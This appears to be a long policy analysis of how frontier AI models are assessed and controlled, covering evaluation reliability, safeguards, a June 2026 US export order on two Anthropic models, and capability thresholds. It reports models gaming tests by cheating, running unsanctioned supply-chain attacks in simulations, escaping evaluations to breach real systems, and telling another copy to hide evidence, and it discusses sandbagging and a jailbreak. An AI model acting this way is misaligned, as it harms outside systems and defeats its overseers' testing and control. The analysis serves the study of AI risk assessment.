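*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates how much developers and users can improve a finished model. It reviews published results on techniques such as better prompting, tool use and scaffolds, and converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The factor was more than 5 for most of the techniques and more than 20 for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

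Those figures describe the models and techniques of 2023. Newer evidence comes from before-and-after tests of particular systems, such as the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons. These tests are more reliable for the system tested, but their results have no common unit, so an assessor cannot use them to work out a standard amount to add to any model's score.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, show how a model's capabilities can change while its name stays the same. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in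 the model's development), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per version are too few to rule out chance. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes on "The Last Ones" were spread randomly across the 20 attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result makes a real improvement more likely, and AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. An assessor's verdict on "Claude Mythos Preview" therefore needs to specify which checkpoint was tested.

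### Marking, and the testers' skill

METR (2026), a research non-profit, got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks from one set of test runs. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

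METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest figure. The model's weights, scaffold and recorded behaviour were the same in all three calculations.

METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. The 95% confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. That judgment is reasonable, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

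How cheating should be scored depends on the danger being assessed. It should count as failure when the question is whether a model can do a programmer's job. When the concern is hacking, there is reason to count some cheating as success, because an attacker would find it useful to get hidden source code out of a protected environment. The issue will come up often, since Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. METR believes that how often a model cheats also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the task.

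Outside testers may also lack the knowledge to get a model's best performance. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness. Testers without such help can easily choose poor settings. OpenAI says it has traced surprisingly low scores on more than one public benchmark, including ARC-AGI-3, to generic harnesses that dropped the model's reasoning.

### Safeguards

Anthropic sells one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. Both have the same underlying capability, but one may help with requests that the other refuses.

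Safeguards can also vary between users of the same product. OpenAI protects its models against cyber abuse with trained refusals, classifiers (programs that look for signs of abuse) and later detection of threats. It has also trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so two people could send Astra the same request and get different answers.

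A test "without safeguards" may still leave some of them in place. Switching off the classifiers does not remove the trained refusals, which are part of the weights. For its work on Sol, METR had both the final version and one it calls "railfree", so it did not have to rely on switching off classifiers.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to see what Astra would attempt if nothing intervened. AISI asked Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk.

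Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI changed the prompt to limit Astra explicitly to a list of local targets, it still occasionally completed such an attack against simulated targets on the internet.

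These percentages do not measure capability, because nobody had asked for the attacks. They also describe a configuration that the public does not get, and they do not show how many of the attacks OpenAI's classifiers would have stopped. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval. The rate might well have been lower if the reply had been a plain no.

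### Tests that a model recognises

A test is a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and acted differently. A model that recognises a simulation might be more careful than usual, or it might attack more freely because no real system is at stake.

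Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying it is "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Related behaviour has already occurred in the real world. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a breach by AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The incident shows that the concern is realistic, but an assessor cannot infer from it how often Astra would do the same.

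More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, but they are also more dangerous. OpenAI describes an exercise in which AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. AISI had also disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers. Internet access can let agents reach real systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the open internet.

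METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and it takes some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring catches obvious cheating, it would probably catch more serious problems too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR says that traditional testing before release cannot rule out such concealment, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of concealment, but OpenAI itself says that auditors need methods that go beyond this.

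The corresponding danger in a capability test is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. METR does not report that Sol did this. If a model did, testers might not see its best performance even if they worked harder, and a low score would provide little reassurance.

### Testing for an upper bound

Defenders of per-model assessment have an answer to the 243 combinations. Testers do not have to try them all if they try the most dangerous one. They remove the safeguards, supply good tools and a large computing budget, and do their best to elicit the model's full ability. Call that configuration c\*, and let A be the set of configurations that somebody intent on misuse could realistically put together. If

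f(c) ≤ f(c\*) for every c in A,

then a model that cannot do a dangerous task in c\* cannot do it anywhere in A. One test covers a shop's help desk, a coding agent and an account whose owner has got past the safeguards.

The logic is sound and answers much of the objection that results depend on configuration, but only when the model fails. If the model succeeds in c\*, the assessor learns that it is dangerous with good tools and no safeguards. That matters a great deal if someone might steal the weights or if users can defeat the safeguards. To determine whether the product on sale is dangerous, the assessor still has to examine the safeguards.

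The inequality also needs evidence, which is hard to get even with a thorough test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

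AISI nevertheless says these results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security adds that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. The same presumably applies to Sol. Its failures are good evidence that it could not break into Zero Energy alone with AISI's set-up, but they do not show that a skilled criminal would fail with its help. AISI did not measure how much any of the models would help a human attacker.

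In other respects the test was easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had to turn off one set of Windows security features. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. If a model fails against such an easy target, the upper bound on its ability is stronger, because it would probably fail against a better-defended network too. The Astra models succeeded, which is less alarming given how weak the defences were. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

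At $168 a run, directly testing each of 243 configurations ten times would cost about $408,000, which a large developer could easily afford. However, real configurations are not limited to three settings for each scaffold or tool, and testers cannot try scaffolds or tools that nobody has built yet.

An upper bound on a model's ability is most credible when extra effort has stopped helping. If testers have doubled the token budget, tried several scaffolds and fine-tuned the model, and it still makes no progress on the task, further effort will probably not change the conclusion. The testing of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" did not meet this standard, because AISI found that performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. Astra's nearly constant scores with the Provider Adapter don't provide an upper bound either, because the model had solved almost everything in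 the test.

How far a model falls short also matters. A model that gets stuck at step 3 of a 32-step attack and one that gets stuck at step 30 have both failed, but it would be rash to clear the second. Changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Mythos Preview finished twice as many attacks after a change of checkpoint. Gains on one test do not translate exactly to another, but an assessor should want a model to fall short by more than improvements of this size could make up.

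The bound also depends on the testers being at least as skilled and well funded as the people they are worried about, and on the model not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). The bound is easier to defend while the developer keeps the weights, because the developer can then limit fine-tuning and close accounts. Bounding each model separately is not enough, because people can misuse models in combination even when assessors have judged each one safe.

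Even a careful upper bound can become too low as tools improve. The set A grows as people write better scaffolds and can afford longer runs, while c\* remains the best that the testers could manage at the time. It is hard to forecast how long a result will last. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but by 1 December it had reported that two models had. This suggests that assessors should not rely on their own guess about how long a reassuring result will remain valid, although those were newer models and so do not show how fast an old model improves with better tools. Assessors can instead publish what c\* contained and name the changes that would call the result into question, such as a new checkpoint, a much larger token budget or a better scaffold. Developers can then refer to those changes in their rules on when to retest.

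## The June 2026 US export order on two named models

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two named models within about a day of senior officials hearing of a flaw in one model's safeguards, and lifted them 18 days later. Testers, by contrast, may need weeks or months to put a credible upper bound on what a model can do. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first time anyone had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

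### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered the heavily protected Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber capabilities.

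Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rozenshtein summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

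At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US. The order therefore covered a Canadian working in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

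The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone that evening.

Two weeks later, Lutnick partly relented. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to have Mythos 5. An annex named the partners, which included over 100 US companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place longer, although Fable 5 was the more protected model.

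Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter that day, he wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In export control, diversion means an item reaching someone not supposed to have it. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July but kept Mythos 5 to a set of vetted US organisations.

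Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credits the single new filter with ending the standoff, but Anthropic may have had to concede more. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases",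 which he did not explain.

### The legal mechanism

BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors bound for China. Those letters named specific buyers that might be involved in weapons work, whereas the letter to Anthropic named two products and covered every foreign buyer.

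Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

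The order reached people inside the United States through the idea of a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India. The EAR applies the idea to a "release" of technology or source code. If the weights are controlled, Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with them probably receive controlled technology in this sense. A customer, by contrast, sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

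Existing rules mostly suggest that answering a prompt does not release technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown points out that the bill implies BIS lacks this power now.

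Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run. Such reconstruction is also possible but laborious, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because a well-funded laboratory can automate its questions. A bigger weakness in Commerce's argument is that distillation has little to do with the flaw that prompted the order and is possible with any good hosted model.

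A second argument concerns a model's answers. The EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's outputs. That would give Commerce a much better reason to control particular answers than two whole models, and Lutnick's letter did not identify the answers or the controlled items they might help somebody make. Lutnick could not use a control-list entry for the models either, because in 2025 the administration had rescinded the planned entry for model weights. Even if BIS had kept it, that entry would not clearly have covered ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

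A court could have settled the question after Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the shutdown had cut off Legion's developers in Canada, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. It also cited the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" from controls under a separate emergency-powers law.

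Legion dropped its claims days after the withdrawal (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026), so the suit ended without a ruling on whether answering a prompt is an export. One of Legion's lawyers warned that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

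### The model, its safeguards or foreign access

The order named two models, the evidence behind it was about the safeguards of only one, and the restriction depended on the user's nationality. No single concern easily explains all three.

Concern about the underlying model would explain why Lutnick restricted both products, since both use it. But the model had not become more capable since its release three days earlier, and CEPA reports that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before then. The order also left Americans free to use the model.

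If the concern was the flaw in Fable's safeguards, restricting Fable made sense but restricting Mythos 5 did not. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic protected it mainly by choosing who received it, so a way past Fable's safeguards revealed nothing new about Mythos or its users. The order also did not apply to a criminal with a US passport, who could have exploited the flaw as easily as anyone abroad.

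Foreign access fits the wording of the order best. However, the order treated a Canadian who writes software for lawyers the same as a hacker in a hostile intelligence service. The more usual "is informed" letter, which names the dangerous buyer, would have let officials treat the two differently, but only if they had known who the dangerous buyers were.

The way the controls ended suggests that the government was judging deployments rather than the models themselves. Anthropic describes a new classifier for Fable 5 and mentions no change to the underlying model. Mythos 5 returned once Lutnick was satisfied about who would have access. If Anthropic's account is complete, Commerce cleared the same models on 30 June that it had restricted on 12 June, with different safeguards and, for Mythos, an approved list of users.

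### The dispute over what the flaw exposed

Anthropic's main defence was that less capable models could do what Amazon had demonstrated. It reported that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do this too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The government restricted none of these other models. If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk of what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero.

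Anthropic says it set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Bypassing this safety margin may therefore give a user only routine help with defending software. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique produced only this kind of help and did not give access to the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual.

This defence warrants some caution. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the outcome. It named the models in its comparison but did not report the tools, prompts or number of attempts. Its account also became less reassuring. On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but it did not mention the code for exploiting one until 30 June.

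The government never set out its case in full. Sacks described the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a reluctant last resort. A stronger argument starts from Anthropic's statement that the hacking abilities of Mythos were too powerful for a broad public release. Fable 5 gave hundreds of millions of people access to the same underlying model, restricted only by safeguards, and a company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success got past some of those safeguards within days. Its demonstration showed only the minimum that the bypass could do, so weaker models could match it and still fall short of what a more skilled attacker might get from Fable by the same method.

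This argument gives officials a reason to act on one model and not others, since a bypass of a weaker model's safeguards exposes less. It also supports acting quickly, because the government can restore access if the worry proves groundless, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

The argument justifies a halt of a few days much better than one of 18 days. Once the government and Anthropic had the report and the model, they could test whether the bypass unlocked anything that weaker models could not do. Waiting also created security risks. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Those defenders included the organisations using Mythos 5 to find holes in their own systems. Nobody can tell from the public record whether the shutdown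 prevented an attack or delayed repairs that would have prevented one.

There is little independent evidence. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it was not an independent reviewer. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings, quoted in R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, thought that the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". This supports Anthropic, though it is one person's judgment.

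On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked about the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). More than a month later, Rasser still described a process with no independent validation or public written record. He puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30, which would make it hard for the government to check claims about a model's capabilities quickly on its own.

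A political dispute between the government and Anthropic makes the reasons for the export order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Courts later disagreed about the Pentagon's action. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, while Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington found it justified on national security grounds. These cases concerned the Pentagon's measures, so they do not establish whether Lutnick acted on the evidence about Fable 5 or partly to punish Anthropic.

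### The four assumptions in practice

The order is better evidence about controlling a named model than about assessing one. The government published no reasoning linking test results to a verdict, so the episode cannot show whether a careful assessment of Fable 5 would have failed. It does show what happened when officials imposed a control on a named general-purpose model, and how far the assumptions behind dual-use assessment held.

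The assumption that the item would stay the same held only for the weights, and even that depends on Anthropic's account. Within three weeks, Anthropic changed the product by replacing a classifier, without altering the model or its name. This made Fable 5 harder to misuse, but a developer could just as easily loosen a classifier after an official had cleared the model, and an entry that listed only the name would not show the change.

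The models were not limited to a fixed set of uses. An order prompted by fears of hacking also blocked every other use, including Legion's work on software for lawyers. A narrower order against cybersecurity uses would have spared Legion, but it would still have stopped people from using the models to defend against hacking.

The dangerous use was largely known in advance. Anthropic had built safeguards against cyberattacks, and two governments had reviewed the model before its release, but nobody could list every prompt that might get past those safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that a rule demanding perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. Anthropic likewise claimed that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases.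 The prediction is self-interested but plausible if no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance.

The assumption that a controlled item has an identifiable holder held up best. One letter to one company took two models offline worldwide within hours, which no government could do with machine tools already on factory floors. The letter worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it could switch off. But a licence is useful only if somebody can tell permitted recipients from others, and Anthropic did not know its users' nationality, so the licence requirement in effect shut off the models for everyone.

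This difficulty may be temporary. A provider that had already checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and the 26 June list of approved organisations shows that the same legal tool can be applied selectively. The June shutdown is therefore weak evidence that every export control on a hosted model must affect all its users.

### Remedies short of a shutdown

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security agency that could match its remedies to the severity of the threat. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and closer monitoring. A moderate increase in misuse could lead to narrower access, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would triage an urgent claim within 72 hours and publish a written determination within 30 days. Much would depend on the triage. In the dispute over Fable 5, a repair was the right remedy if Anthropic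 described the flaw correctly, but an emergency order was right if Sacks did.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks that might make such disputes easier to settle. The current proposal has four criteria: how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Assessors would judge the jailbreak itself, so they could respond to it without condemning the whole model. However, the scale is the companies' own proposal, and its first criterion requires the same comparison with other models that the government and Anthropic could not agree on in June.

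Mayer Brown suggests a remedy within export control. BIS could identify the technical characteristics that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. The same rule would then apply to any developer whose model had those characteristics, and developers would know before a release what level of capability would make a model subject to export controls.

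## Capability thresholds

The published rule that Mayer Brown proposes is one form of capability threshold. A capability threshold sets a level of ability in a risk area, and every developer whose model reaches that level must apply the same safeguards or accept the same restrictions. If a hacking threshold had been in force in June 2026, the government would have had to restrict either every model that could do what Amazon had demonstrated or none of them. A compute threshold depends instead on the amount of computation used in training.

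AI companies wrote the first capability thresholds, in voluntary policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

### Setting a threshold, step by step

A developer first chooses which risks to cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for a risk. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, it must be something people could not already cause with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks,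 and AI that speeds up AI research.

The developer then models the threat. For its lower level of biological weapons capability, OpenAI assumes the attackers are terrorists who have a basic technical background but need help to make a known agent.

A developer defines a capability threshold by working backwards from the harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this threshold a critical capability level.

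The developer next chooses proxy tests to indicate whether a model may have reached the level. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on fixing failed laboratory procedures. For its automated tests, OpenAI decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have reached the level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs a high score alongside other evidence and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

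The developer also needs a safety margin, because models improve between tests and testers miss some of what a model can do. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" low enough that it should notice a model's progress before the model reaches the critical level. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and their scores double every four months. Scores could grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests, so the company would have to set its alert threshold at about 35% of the critical score.

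Margins in practice are less exact. Anthropic included a sixfold buffer in its first policy in 2023 and dropped it in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure. In a review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one risk area to establish the buffer, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques.

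Finally, the developer sets the safeguards that the level requires. When a model reaches OpenAI's High level, staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could occur in the planned deployment, matches each to a safeguard, and gives evidence of how well the safeguard works. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

### The current levels

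The three companies' levels for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare. Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and refers to uplift, meaning how much better people perform with the model's help.

| Level | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Secure the model to a High standard, and add safeguards against misuse before outside release |
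| OpenAI Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, potentially catastrophic weapons | Maintain or improve existing protections, such as classifiers, access controls and security |
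| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Give attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Approve a written safety case before outside release, and secure the weights against theft |

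The lower levels describe similar attackers but use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline helps prevent gradual increases in risk from being missed. If four successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20%, none looks alarming compared with the one before, but together they roughly double it.

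All three companies leave themselves some room to consider what competitors do. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind can consider the weaker safeguards of other public models when it judges how much risk its own would add. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve any decision that relies heavily on an argument about competitors.

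The higher levels differ more in their consequences. Under OpenAI's policy, development would stop, at least for a time, if a model could help experts create a new biological threat. Under Anthropic's policy, a similar finding leads to wider protections and advice to governments but does not automatically halt development. Google DeepMind has no second weapons level, but in April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

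For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a goal. Google DeepMind has one cyber level, which again depends on additional expected harm at severe scale.

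### Deriving a level from a tolerable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, such as a maximum increase in expected deaths, while a capability threshold is an ability that makes a model too risky without further measures. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to choose a tolerable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

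A simple model of one kind of attack shows how the derivation works:

Expected deaths a year = potential attackers × share who try each year × chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, 1% of them try each year, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. An AI model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%:

- Without the model: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year
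- With the model: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 500 deaths a year

The model adds 400 expected deaths a year. Suppose the risk threshold is 100 additional deaths a year. With ten attempts a year, the chance of success could rise only from 0.1% to 0.2% before reaching that threshold. The corresponding capability threshold is therefore the ability to double an attacker's chance of success, and this model far exceeds it. To bring the additional deaths down to 100, safeguards would have to deny the model's help to 75% of attackers, assuming that those refused still succeed 0.1% of the time.

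All four inputs are guesses. Nobody has a list of potential attackers, and the share of them who try might rise if a model makes an attack look feasible. If that share doubled to 2%, the expected deaths with the model would be 1,000 a year, even if the model gave each attacker no more help than before. Deaths per success could range from none to millions, and a few extreme cases would dominate the average.

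Tests of the model provide evidence only about an attack's chance of success, and that evidence is indirect. A laboratory study might show that volunteers with the model complete twice as many steps of a harmless procedure, but this would not mean that the model doubles the chance of a successful attack. Experience does not help much either, because at the assumed rates one attack would succeed every 100 years without the model and every 20 years with it. Many years could pass without a successful attack before anyone knew whether the estimate was right.

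Errors in these guesses move the capability threshold a long way. The table keeps the limit of 100 additional deaths and changes only the number of potential attackers:

| Potential attackers | Highest tolerable chance of success | Increase over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 11 times as high |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | Twice as high |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 10% higher |

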